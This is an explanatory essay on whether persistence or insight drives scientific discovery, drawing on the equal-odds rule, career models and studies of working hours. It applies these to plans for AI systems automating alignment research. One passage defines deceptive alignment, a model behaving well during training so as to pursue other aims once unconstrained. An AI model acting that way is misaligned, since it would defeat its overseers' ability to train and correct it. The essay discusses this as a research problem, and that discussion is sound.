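# Persistence and insight in research, and whether AI can automate alignment work

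## What do persistence and insight mean in research, and why do they matter for automating alignment work?

Research advances partly through long effort and partly through occasional good ideas. How much each contributes is an old question in the study of science, and it became a practical one when companies began using AI systems to do research on AI. A company can run thousands of copies of such a system day and night, but the best human experts are still better at judging which problems are worth working on and which results to believe. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The question is how much of it large numbers of persistent but middling AI researchers could do.

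*Persistence* here means sustained effort on a problem. One can measure it by hours worked, attempts made, or willingness to carry on after failure. These measures can differ, since a mathematician may spend three years on a single attempt. *Ability* is a researcher's stable capacity to produce good work from a given amount of time and resources. An *insight* is an idea that reframes a problem or reveals a way to solve it, and that routine extension of known methods would not have produced. An insight is a single event, so a researcher of modest ability can have one. *Research taste* is skill at choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, including knowing when to give up on an approach.

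The industrial synthesis of ammonia mixed all of these. Chemists around 1900 knew that nitrogen and hydrogen could combine into ammonia, but so little of the gas converted that the reaction looked useless. Fritz Haber realized that he didn't need a high yield from each pass. He could run the reaction at very high pressure, remove a little ammonia each time and recirculate the remaining gas. By 1909 he had a working bench apparatus, but its catalyst, osmium, was far too scarce for a factory. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team then ran thousands of tests on other catalysts, in parallel in small reactors. When a Swedish iron ore did surprisingly well where pure iron had done badly, Mittasch guessed that the impurities were responsible and steered the search towards iron with deliberate additives. Industry still uses a close relative of the catalyst his team found.

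Nearly all the hours in that story went into testing. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points to a similar imbalance, citing Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That fairly describes where the labour goes, but it doesn't show how much the rare idea was worth, since BASF would have had little reason to test thousands of catalysts without Haber's apparatus.

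### An accounting identity

A simple product keeps the quantities apart:

**important findings = researchers × hours × attempts per hour × hit rate**

The *hit rate* is the share of attempts that turn out to be important. Persistence adds hours and attempts. Good taste mostly raises the hit rate, and ability can raise both the hit rate and the number of attempts per hour.

If the number of findings is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, people with a lot of computers can hope to make up for a low success rate with more attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten human researchers each work 2,000 hours a year, make one attempt per 100 hours, and succeed once in 50 attempts. Together they make 200 attempts and four important findings a year. If 1,000 copies of an AI run all 8,760 hours of the year and each makes one attempt every 20 hours, they make 438,000 attempts.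 Even if only one in 10,000 succeeds, a rate 200 times worse than the humans', the copies produce about 44 findings. Their success rate could fall to roughly one in 110,000 before the ten humans matched them. But if a finding needs an idea that the AI will never have, the success rate for that finding is zero, and adding copies won't help.

As bookkeeping the identity is always true. As a forecast of what happens when someone multiplies the researchers by a hundred, it works only if the other terms stay where they were, and that takes two assumptions which are easy to miss. (Whether the hit rate holds steady as output grows has its own literature for human scientists, where the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's *equal-odds rule* is the claim that it does.)

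One assumption is that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 63%. But if a thousand copies of one model all try the same idea, that counts as only one attempt, and the chance of success is still 0.1%. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic ran a team of research agents without assigning them different directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas.

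The identity also assumes that no attempt has to wait for another. *Parallel* work can be done by many at the same time, as with Mittasch's reactors. *Serial* work has to wait for the result of an earlier step. If a solution needs ten three-week steps, each depending on the one before, it takes 30 weeks whether one team works on it or a thousand do.

### Four ways to add AI labour

People who speak of "more AI labour" may have any of four things in mind, and each changes a different term.

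| Way of adding labour | Term it raises | Effect on steps that must come in order |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hours | Hours | Finishes them sooner, up to the limit of a 168-hour week |
| Faster thinking | Attempts per hour | Shortens the thinking between experiments, but not the experiments |
| More copies | Researchers | None, unless copies try rival versions of a step at once |
| Better thinking | Hit rate | Avoids wrong turns, and sometimes whole steps |

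Longer hours reach their limit first, because an AI that never stops works only 4.2 times as long as a person on a 40-hour week. The number of copies is limited only by the price of computing power, which is why arguments about automated research are mostly about copies. When steps must be done in order, making an AI think several times faster helps more than running the same number of copies, though research as a whole still speeds up by less than the thinking does. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making each worker about five times as fast would only double the overall pace of AI progress. Better thinking differs from the other three because it can raise a success rate from zero to a small positive number.

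### What alignment research involves

Developers shape today's language models partly through human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that humans will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, so current methods will not work for such systems. Much alignment research is an attempt to find methods that will.

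Empirical alignment research can be checked by experiment. In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, researchers train a large, capable model on the answers of a smaller, weaker one, mistakes included. The weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and the strong model for a future system more capable than its supervisors. Anthropic scores the result on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it performs as well as it possibly could. Anyone with an idea for better training can therefore test it and get a score.

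*Conceptual* alignment research has to be judged largely by argument. For example, a model is deceptively aligned, roughly, if it behaves well during training because doing so serves some other aim, which it would pursue once training no longer constrained it. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the example of defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to build a test for it, and then being confident that the test measures the right thing, as hard work. A test built on a bad definition still produces scores, and only argument can show that they measure the wrong property.

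The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, places these on a longer scale. The easy end is work judged only by whether a number went up. Next comes ordinary science, with its hypotheses, predictions and checkable mathematics, and he puts a lot of alignment research there. Conceptual work is at the far end, with philosophy and futurism, where he notes that humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

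In March 2026, Africa divided research by type of task. He expected AI to take over well-specified execution, such as running a known test on a new model, almost entirely within 6 to 12 months. He expected open-ended technical work inside a known field to follow less evenly. He did not expect AI to replace human judgement within 18 months in turning a vague worry into a precise question or in deciding which directions matter. He thought most of the research agendas he knew were stuck at that point. His evidence was thin, as he acknowledges, because he knew of no good benchmark for making questions precise. Still, his division is a usable description of a *mid-capability AI researcher*, an AI that does routine research competently but falls short of the best human experts at framing problems and choosing directions.

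### How automating it became a plan

The plan to hand alignment research to AI traces fairly clearly to *alignment mvp* (Leike, 2022), which Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI. He proposed that humans need not solve the whole problem themselves. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", a start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product. Here it meant an AI just aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning its more capable successors.

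Leike expected this system to work faster than the best human experts and try more things in parallel, but he did not require it to be smarter than them. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having one, and asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. In terms of the identity, he was accepting a low hit rate and relying on people to pick out the hits. Because the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, automation would let organisations make more progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

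He anticipated the objection that people may be unable to recognise a good proposal, and answered that the same weakness would block good proposals from humans. That is true, but a million machine-made ideas would depend far more on the judges' ability than the much smaller number humans produce. He was more concerned that an AI able to do alignment research would probably resemble one that speeds up AI development in general, and might speed up that development more than it speeds up alignment research.

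OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) states that the company's goal is to build an AI that helps solve all other alignment problems. In July 2023 the company founded a "superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. The first target was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then scale up with vast amounts of computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike took the idea to Anthropic.

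The plan to automate alignment work always required more than persistence. In AXRP's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike separated designing and running experiments from deciding what to research. He expected the machine-learning field to automate the experiments anyway, and said the special task for alignment was to automate decisions about what to research.

Carlsmith later set the bar higher than Leike had, reserving the name "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He wants one because, if AI labour drives the development of more powerful AI while safety work depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. He also thinks that AIs good only at empirical work could do a huge amount of it, including research on how to check and trust conceptual work done by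 AI. If that is right, a mid-capability AI researcher could be very useful well before anyone builds an alignment MVP.

### AI's share of laboratory research in late 2026

AI companies already use AI that can work without tiring. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays in its research organisation for every human workday. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a full automated researcher by March 2028.

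In September Anthropic published an index of how far AI has taken over its research and development. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while a human supervises. No category of work was fully autonomous. Copies of Claude studied the tasks and graded the level of automation, so the figure depends on a model's assessment of its own role. According to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic simultaneously in August, and safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic points out that safety research often needs less computing power than training large models, so the 6% probably understates the effort.

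People still make most of the decisions about research direction. At OpenAI, they set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write, though planning takes few words when humans do it, too. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial of six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

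The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts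 of model training, though researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life".

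## Do scientists who produce more also make more important discoveries?

On average, yes. In most samples the scientists with the longest publication lists also have the most highly cited papers. It is harder to say whether they owe this to anything besides having more tries. Simonton's equal-odds rule is the claim that, on average, they don't. Its usual form is a straight line:

**H = ρT + u**

T is the total number of works a scientist has produced, H is the number of those that became hits, ρ (rho) is the average hit rate, and u is noise. If ρ is 5%, a scientist with 20 papers should expect one hit and 19 misses, and a scientist with 200 papers should expect ten hits and 190 misses.

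The rule combines a claim about people with a claim about careers. Across scientists, hit rate has no correlation with total output, so prolific people are on average no more or less careful than others. Within one career, the hit rate doesn't change with experience, so a scientist's best years are the years with the most works. Siler, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals*, quote Simonton's description of the link between hits and total works as "positive, linear, stochastic, and stable". Either claim could hold without the other. If everyone's hit rate halved at 50, the claim about careers would be false, but prolific and unprolific people could still have the same average hit rate.

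Despite its name, the equal odds rule allows scientists to differ in their chance of a hit, as long as those differences are unrelated to output. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, treat u as partly a record of such personal differences. Some scientists are "mass producers", who publish a lot but rarely attract citations, and others are "perfectionists", who publish little but whose papers are almost always influential.

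*Strict Equal Odds* (Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, 2020) examines a stricter version of the equal-odds rule, in which all scientists share one hit rate. The two versions predict different amounts of scatter in scientists' hit counts. If each paper independently has a 5% chance of being a hit, a scientist with 200 papers can expect ten hits, give or take about three. Wider scatter among real scientists probably means that their hit rates differ, while narrower scatter is evidence against even the looser version of the rule.

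### Why the odds might be equal

Simonton's explanation is Darwinian. Creative people keep forming new combinations of ideas, most of the combinations are useless, and some process of selection keeps the few that work. Hambrick (1998), summarising Simonton's main 1997 paper on the subject, explains that the combining is "blind" because nobody can predict which combination will be useful. Knowledge can still narrow the search. A chemist looking for a catalyst doesn't consider every substance, but beyond what chemists already know, logic and experience give little guidance.

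Scientists discard most of their own ideas, their colleagues ignore most published work, and only a few results matter outside their field. When scientists finish a work, they can't foresee how others will receive it, so each work has roughly the same chance of success.

Simonton (2000), in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, gives several reasons why practice may not improve creative work. Unlike a gymnast, who can repeat a perfect routine, a novelist gets no credit for writing the same novel twice. A work's success also depends on many features that interact. Feedback is poor, since creators mostly learn whether a work succeeded but not why, critics disagree, and standards change.

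The results of Simonton's own test in that paper didn't fit the theory neatly. He compared the success of 911 operas by 59 composers with how much each composer had already written. Success followed curved trends rather than simply rising with experience or staying level. The lack of a simple rise counts against the view that creativity is a skill like chess. Simonton thought the curves might reflect the harm of specialising too much and the benefits of working in several genres. If success depends on experience in this way, the odds of success are not quite constant.

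Critics of blind variation object that a thinker's tries are not separate. In *Probing the Mind Behind the (Literal and Figurative) Lightbulb* (2014), the psychologist Liane Gabora argues that Simonton counts ideas as if they were unconnected objects. In her view, people rework an idea, and each version builds on the earlier ones. Human memory also brings related things to mind together, so it would be very wasteful for a thinker to start afresh after each failed trial. Mittasch's search for an ammonia catalyst supports her, since he used one odd result to decide where to look next.

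Gabora's objection is a stronger argument against the theory that scientists choose blindly among their ideas than against the equal-odds rule. Hit rates can be constant even when scientists choose well. If scientists with excellent judgement finished only projects that they thought had at least a one in ten chance of mattering, those with many such projects would publish more than those with few, but their hit rates would be much the same. So evidence for equal odds is not evidence that scientists choose blindly.

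### The model of a career

Simonton also turned the theory into a model of how output changes over a working life. A person starts with a stock of *m* potential works. At any time some of the stock is untouched, some consists of ideas in development, and the rest is finished. Each year the person turns a fraction *a* of the untouched stock into ideas in development, and a fraction *b* of the ideas in development into finished works. Simonton calls *a* the ideation rate and *b* the elaboration rate. Solving the equations gives the number of works finished per year:

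**p(t) = c(e^(−at) − e^(−bt))**

Here t is the number of years since the career began (not the person's age), e is the constant 2.718…, and c = abm/(b − a) sets the height of the curve. Output starts at zero because nothing is in development yet. It climbs as ideas in development accumulate, then falls as the stock of potential ideas runs down.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at t = ln(b/a)/(b − a). For a = 0.04 and b = 0.05, that is ln(1.25)/0.01, about 22 years into the career. Someone who starts at 25 would peak at about 47. With these rates c is 0.2m, so a scientist with a stock of 300 potential works would finish about five in the peak year. A scientist with twice the stock would finish twice as many but peak at the same time, because m doesn't appear in the formula for when the peak occurs.

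According to UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?*, the model implies that older people produce about half as much as they did at their peak, but more than in their first decade. With the example rates, output is 50% of the peak 60 years into the career and averages about 45% of the peak over the first ten years. The rates depend on the field. Simonton expects poets to peak early and fade quickly, and historians to peak late.

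If the hit rate is constant, hits rise and fall with total output, and a person's best work will most likely come around the time they produce the most. Age then matters only because it changes how much people produce.

The model's fit to real careers is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because many formulas can produce a hump. Hambrick notes that an ordinary polynomial can fit the data as well. Simonton replied that his parameters, unlike a polynomial's, have psychological meaning. But nobody can measure m before a career is under way, and Simonton conceded that a and b don't correspond to specific mental processes.

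### Comparing scientists with themselves

In *And, not or*, Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017) provide the cleanest test of the claim about careers. They used nearly 200,000 papers that more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences published between 1980 and 2006. They compared different years within each member's career, so they didn't have to decide whether a mathematician with 40 papers is as productive as a biologist with 200.

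In a member's more productive years, their most cited paper tended to have more citations than in less productive years, and their least cited paper tended to have fewer. The average paper was no better or worse.

Michalska-Smith and Allesina then randomly reassigned each member's citation counts among that member's papers, keeping the number of papers published each year the same. The shuffled careers showed nearly the same pattern as the real ones. Similarly, someone who rolls a die ten times will usually get a higher maximum and a lower minimum than someone who rolls the same die twice.

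In most of the comparisons where real and shuffled careers differed, busy years brought slightly less benefit in the real careers, which suggests a small trade-off between quantity and quality. The shuffling also doesn't test the claim across scientists, because each scientist kept their own citation counts.

In many careers, the odds of producing a hit seem to rise for a while, at a time that is hard to predict. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, as it would be if every paper had the same odds. But the second and third most cited papers tend to fall closer to the top one than chance would predict. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) finds the same clustering among scientists' top five papers in a different database. Comparing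 one year with the next could easily miss a streak, since it may cover both years.

Institutions can also affect the hit rate. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 US academics for five years before and five years after tenure, when a university makes a job permanent. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its subfield and year. Hit rates were higher before tenure than after. In laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, academics kept publishing at close to their peak rate after tenure, but fewer of their papers were hits. They also took up more novel and riskier work. In comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system, a researcher's top paper was equally likely to come anywhere in their sequence of papers.

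Some of that decline may come from how people enter the sample. All these academics won tenure, which committees award partly for successful early papers. People chosen after a lucky run will on average do worse afterwards, even if nothing about them has changed. Selection may also explain some of the decline that Siler and colleagues found in 347 economics journals. An author's citations fell with each further article in the same journal, though repeat authors still did better than first-timers. Authors with well-cited articles were more likely to return to a journal, so the earlier articles of repeat authors include more than their share of lucky ones.

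*Scientific elite revisited* (2020) demonstrates this problem most clearly. When Nobel laureates' prize-winning papers are left out, the best of their remaining papers falls at random, as it does for other scientists. Laureates seem to contradict the rule because they were selected for an early success, so their most cited papers tend to come early in their careers.

### Comparing scientists with each other

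For the claim to hold across scientists, their hit rates must be unrelated to their output, and in several large datasets the two are nearly unrelated. The correlation between total works and average citations per work is between zero and 0.07 among about 1.5 million inventors, 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries, and 20,296 scientists with careers of at least 20 years.

However, a correlation that small can hide a sizeable difference. The average for a scientist with two papers depends heavily on luck, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. Pooling many scientists with similar output removes most of this noise, and two studies that did so found that prolific scientists had higher hit rates.

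Sandström and van den Besselaar (2016), in *Quantity and/or Quality?*, examined about 48,000 researchers in Sweden over four years. The most productive 6.3% accounted for 37% of all papers. If every paper had the same chance of being highly cited, they would also have accounted for about 37% of the papers in the top 1% by citations, but they accounted for 53%. Their papers were nearly twice as likely to reach the top 1% as everyone else's. The pattern varied by field, and in computer science and mathematics, researchers with 9 to 16 papers had no more top papers on average than those with 5 to 8.

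*How Many Is Too Many?* (Larivière and Costas, 2016) used the publication records of 28 million authors. Among medical and life scientists who first published in the early 1980s, those with fewer than ten papers generally had less than 1% of their papers among the world's 1% most cited. For those with more than 200 papers, the share was 2% to 3%.

Scientists who write more papers may be more successful for reasons other than practice. Many of the low-output authors were students who left research after a paper or two. Well-known scientists attract more citations and collaborators, which raises both their output and their apparent hit rate. Senior scientists who are listed on all of their laboratory's papers also get full credit for each one.

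The pattern was also weaker among newcomers. For medical and life scientists who began publishing between 2009 and 2013, the share of top papers stopped rising at around 15 papers and was lower for those with more than 30. Larivière and Costas suggest that young researchers without permanent posts may feel unable to be selective.

The latest tests, from March 2026, seem to conflict. Ribeiro, Sunahara and colleagues (2026), in *Gender shapes the relationship between productivity and journal prestige in science*, studied 6,028 Brazilian researchers who held a prestigious national fellowship. Excluding exceptional performers, those who published more did so in less prestigious journals on average, though this varied by discipline. Among researchers who ever had an exceptional year for output or journal prestige, only 8% of the men and 5% of the women had a year that was exceptional for both.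 Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2021), in *Association between productivity and journal impact across disciplines and career age*, had reported a similar trade-off among elite Brazilian researchers.

*Top performers and top journals* (2026), by contrast, links high output to publishing more in top journals. Both results can be true. Someone with six top-journal papers out of 30 has more of them than someone with four out of ten, but a lower proportion.

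The Brazilian result also shows a problem with studying only eminent scientists. Suppose that entry to an elite group takes ten hits. A member with 50 papers must have a hit rate of at least 20%, while a member with 1,000 papers can get in with 1%. Scientists with few papers and few hits are left out. Within the group, hit rate will seem to fall as output rises, even if the two are unrelated among scientists in general. Brazil's fellowship doesn't apply so strict a rule, but it does select for a strong record, which probably exaggerates the negative link.

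Small elite samples are more useful for showing that hit rates differ from person to person. Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed data on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. A model that gave every surgeon the same hit rate fitted far worse than one that allowed personal rates, and six surgeons had rates well above nearly all the others. Elsberg had written an unusually large number of papers, and an earlier ranking had placed him among the ten most creative, but he had one of the lowest hit rates. A later theory, the Q-model, is about how much of such differences is lasting ability.

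All these studies measure importance by citations or journal prestige, and both are rough guides. *Counting publications and citations* (2013) describes a hypothetical field in which 10% of papers are truly important and 10% are highly cited, but only 3% are both. An important paper in that field has a 30% chance of being highly cited, compared with about 8% for an unimportant one.

Random noise in citations makes scientists' hit rates look much more alike than they are. If 5% of one scientist's papers in that field are important and 20% of another's are, about 9% of the first scientist's papers will be highly cited, and about 12% of the second's. A fourfold difference in real hit rates becomes a measured ratio of less than 1.5. This noise makes the strict form of the rule look more accurate than it is. Fame can have the opposite effect, since people may cite an ordinary paper because a well-known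 person wrote it.

### Why forcing more output need not bring more discoveries

The rule describes works that scientists chose to finish, after they had already dropped most of their ideas, so advice about how much to publish doesn't follow from it. American Scientist's *The Case for Quantity in Science Publishing* argues from the random timing of scientists' best papers that institutions should encourage "steady productivity, patience, and perseverance" instead of asking people to publish less. This may still be good advice.

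Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna has 40 ideas and some sense of which are promising. She writes up the best ten, each with a 10% chance of being a hit, so she expects one hit. Ben has 80 ideas of similar quality. He writes up the best 20 and expects two hits. Ben has twice the output and twice the expected hits, but the same hit rate, which is consistent with the rule.

Now suppose Anna's university demands 20 papers from her. She has to go back to the ideas she rejected, and the best ten of those each have a 2% chance of becoming a hit. Her output doubles, but her expected hits rise by only a fifth, from 1 to 1.2, and her hit rate drops from 10% to 6%. Even this small gain assumes that the extra papers take no time away from the good ones.

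The quota would work as hoped only if the ideas Anna rejected were as good as the ones she kept. That would be an extreme form of blind variation. Even in Simonton's theory, scientists discard poor ideas before anyone else sees them. A publication record can't establish how well they do this, because it leaves out the ideas they discarded.

Australia tried something close to a publication quota when its funding system counted papers without considering where they appeared or how often they were cited. Larivière and Costas cite evidence that researchers responded by publishing more in journals with high acceptance rates and lower impact. This is what one would expect if researchers had been holding back their weaker work, although it was not a controlled experiment and journal impact is a crude measure of discovery.

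Scientists also choose how much effort to put into each paper. *The Publication Choice Problem* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which researchers divide their effort between more and less demanding journals. In the model, stronger researchers always have at least as many papers in the most competitive journal as weaker ones, but they can have fewer papers in total because they put more of their effort into that journal. Pushing them to publish more papers could take effort away from the work that matters most.

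Simonton's career model is consistent with this. Given unlimited time, a person would produce their entire initial stock of potential works, m, however fast they worked. In the earlier example, doubling both the ideation and elaboration rates would raise output over a 40-year career by only about 63%, because the stock would run down sooner. Doubling the stock at the original rates would double the output.

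The hit rate for published papers can't be used directly to estimate what thousands of AI researchers might find, because the estimate requires the success rate per attempt, including attempts a human scientist would have abandoned before writing anything up. The rate per attempt must be lower than the rate per published paper, but publication records don't show by how much.

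## How much do long hours and perseverance add to scientific output?

Highly productive scientists work somewhat longer weeks than their colleagues, but the gap in hours is much smaller than the gap in output. *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems* (Kwiek, 2018) used 2,525 responses to a 2010 survey to compare the most productive tenth of Polish academics in each group of disciplines with the rest. The top tenth spent 23.0 hours a week on research, 21% more than the 19.0 hours the others spent. Over three years, they published about 7.3 times as much, counting an authored book as five articles.

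Dividing one ratio by the other shows that the top tenth produced about six times as many publications per hour of research. Longer hours can account directly for a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of six must have other causes, such as ability, luck, co-authors who did much of the work, or a habit of splitting results into more papers.

These figures are rough because the academics reported their own hours and publications, and only about 11% of those invited took part. The gap varied a lot by field. In physics and mathematics, the top group did 35 hours of research a week and the rest did 22, while in medicine the two groups had almost identical working weeks. But there were only 20 top performers in physics and mathematics and 31 in medicine, so the differences between fields are uncertain.

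### What 3.8% per hour means

Kwiek also controlled for other characteristics, such as rank, age and international collaboration. Among academics in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), each extra weekly hour of research was then associated with 3.8% higher odds of being in the top tenth. He found no significant link in the humanities and social sciences.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The 3.8% increase compounds with each extra hour, so ten extra hours a week multiply the odds by 1.038¹⁰, or about 1.45. Someone with a 10% chance of being in the top tenth has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.45 gives 0.161, a probability of 13.9%. Ten extra hours, a 50% increase on the time an ordinary Polish academic spent on research, are therefore associated with a rise from 10% to about 14%.

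Those are the odds of reaching the top group, and they don't directly estimate how many more papers the ten hours produce. In the life sciences, the threshold for that group was the equivalent of 18 articles in three years. A biologist who went from 17 articles to 18 would join the group by raising output 6%, while one who went from three to nine would triple their output and remain outside it. The odds also don't measure whether any of the papers mattered.

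In the same model, academics who collaborated internationally had seven times the odds of those who didn't. By the arithmetic above, it would take about 52 extra hours of research a week to match that. This doesn't show that collaborating is more effective than working longer, since people who publish a lot also attract foreign collaborators. If long hours help people build such collaborations, the 3.8% figure leaves that benefit out.

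### Working weeks at the top

Kubik, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the 50 most productive researchers in top-tier, broad-scope educational psychology journals*, surveyed 71 researchers who ranked near the top of their field by articles published from 2017 to 2022. They reported working 48.6 hours a week on average, with answers ranging from 30 to 70. They spent about 41% of that time, or roughly 20 hours, on research, and most of the rest on teaching, supervision and administration.

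Twenty hours is close to what Kwiek's ordinary academics reported. The comparison can't show that hours are irrelevant, because it crosses countries and fields, and Kubik and colleagues didn't study a less productive group for comparison. But it does show that people can reach the top of at least one field without working extraordinary hours themselves. These professors had supervised an average of 17 doctoral students over their careers, and their articles averaged 4.2 authors, so their publication lists also reflect many hours of other people's work.

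People who went on to senior careers tended to work longer weeks. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) followed 714 students who were in the first or second year of leading American STEM graduate programmes in 1992. Twenty-five years later, 152 counted as "STEM leaders". Most of these had tenure at a research university, at least 75 publications or large research grants, but 20 patents or a senior post in government or a big company also qualified.

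About three quarters of the sample had reported their working hours in their mid-thirties:

| | Later leaders | Others | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 56.5 hours | 49.4 hours | 0.77 |
| Women | 51.9 hours | 46.0 hours | 0.50 |

If hours follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations means that about 78% of the male leaders worked longer than the average man who didn't become a leader. For women the figure is about 69%. These differences are sizeable for a study of this kind, but the hours of leaders and non-leaders overlapped a lot. The women who became leaders worked only two and a half hours more than the men who didn't.

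Leadership is a measure of career success, which is different from discovery. The comparison group included schoolteachers, managers and people who were leaders outside STEM, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between research careers and other jobs. Scores on the graduate entrance exam didn't distinguish leaders from the rest, but this is weak evidence that ability stops mattering at the top, because about 30% of the men had the maximum mark on the mathematics section. Wai and Brown (2021) note in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* that early test scores among gifted adolescents do correlate with later patents and publications.

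### Do longer hours cause the success?

Part of the correlation between long hours and output probably arises because scientists who publish well win grants and better posts, which often bring more time for research. Kwiek's top performers taught two fewer hours a week than their colleagues, so part of their four extra research hours may have come from lighter teaching. People who love their work may also stay later and have better ideas, in which case cutting their hours would reduce their output less than the correlation implies. But eminent researchers have less to gain from another paper, and if they ease off for that reason, surveys will understate how much long hours contributed to their success.

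The timing of the differences in the study by McCabe and colleagues helps a little in judging whether long hours lead to success or follow from it. In graduate school, before they had much success to respond to, women who later became leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study, compared with 51 for the other women. Men's hours did not differ significantly at that stage, though the future leaders spent about four hours less on leisure and minded long hours and weekend work less. The jobs men had by their mid-thirties could therefore explain much of the large gap in their hours at that age.

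A natural experiment would be better, where something changes some scientists' research time for reasons unrelated to their talent or success. Teaching relief would qualify if universities assigned it by lottery, but they tend to give it to people who are already doing well.

Parenthood is a more promising case, although people choose whether and when to have children. In *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia* (2021), Morgan and colleagues matched the publications of 3,064 North American academics to the dates when they became parents. Mothers' output fell in the short term, which explained most of the gap in output between men and women. Parents as a group were still slightly more productive than people without children, so simply comparing the two groups would have missed the fall in mothers' output.

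The fall in mothers' output is good evidence that time matters, but we can't use it to estimate output per hour, because a new baby also takes away sleep, travel and uninterrupted concentration. Among the top educational psychologists, women who did care work spent 35 hours a week on it and men about 21, while both sexes reported roughly 48 hours of paid work. But the survey included only women who had stayed at the top, so it missed any whom care work had pushed down the rankings.

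### Perseverance as a trait

Perseverance is different from working long hours. A person can work long hours because a boss demands it, or persist with a hard problem for years on ten hours a week. Psychologists have therefore tried to measure perseverance separately. The best-known measure is *grit*, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced in 2007 and defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Its short questionnaire has some items about effort, such as finishing what one starts and not being discouraged by setbacks, and others about keeping the same interests and goals over time.

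Grit is mostly a new name for conscientiousness, the long-studied tendency to be organised, dependable and hard-working. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined results from 88 samples with nearly 67,000 people. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between the two traits was 0.84. The correlation between grit and academic performance was only about 0.18, so grit statistically accounts for about 3% (0.18 squared) of the variation in performance. Questions about effort on the grit questionnaire predicted performance better than questions about steady interests.

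Grit's reputation came partly from a confusion between odds and probability. About 95% of all cadets at West Point, the US military academy, complete its gruelling first summer, compared with about 98% of those who scored one standard deviation above average for grit. The grittier cadets had nearly double the odds of finishing, but an earlier paper had reported this as being 99% more likely to finish.

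Later work suggests that grit matters more for staying than for performing well. Duckworth and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, studied 11,258 West Point cadets. Grit helped predict who would complete the first summer, while cognitive ability was the stronger predictor of grades. Research may need both grit and cognitive ability, since scientists who leave the field early miss the chance to make later discoveries.

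None of this is direct evidence about discoveries, because students and cadets work on tasks set by other people. The closest result for scientists is that the future leaders in the study by McCabe and colleagues seemed somewhat more conscientious than their classmates in graduate school. They were also more self-confident and dominant.

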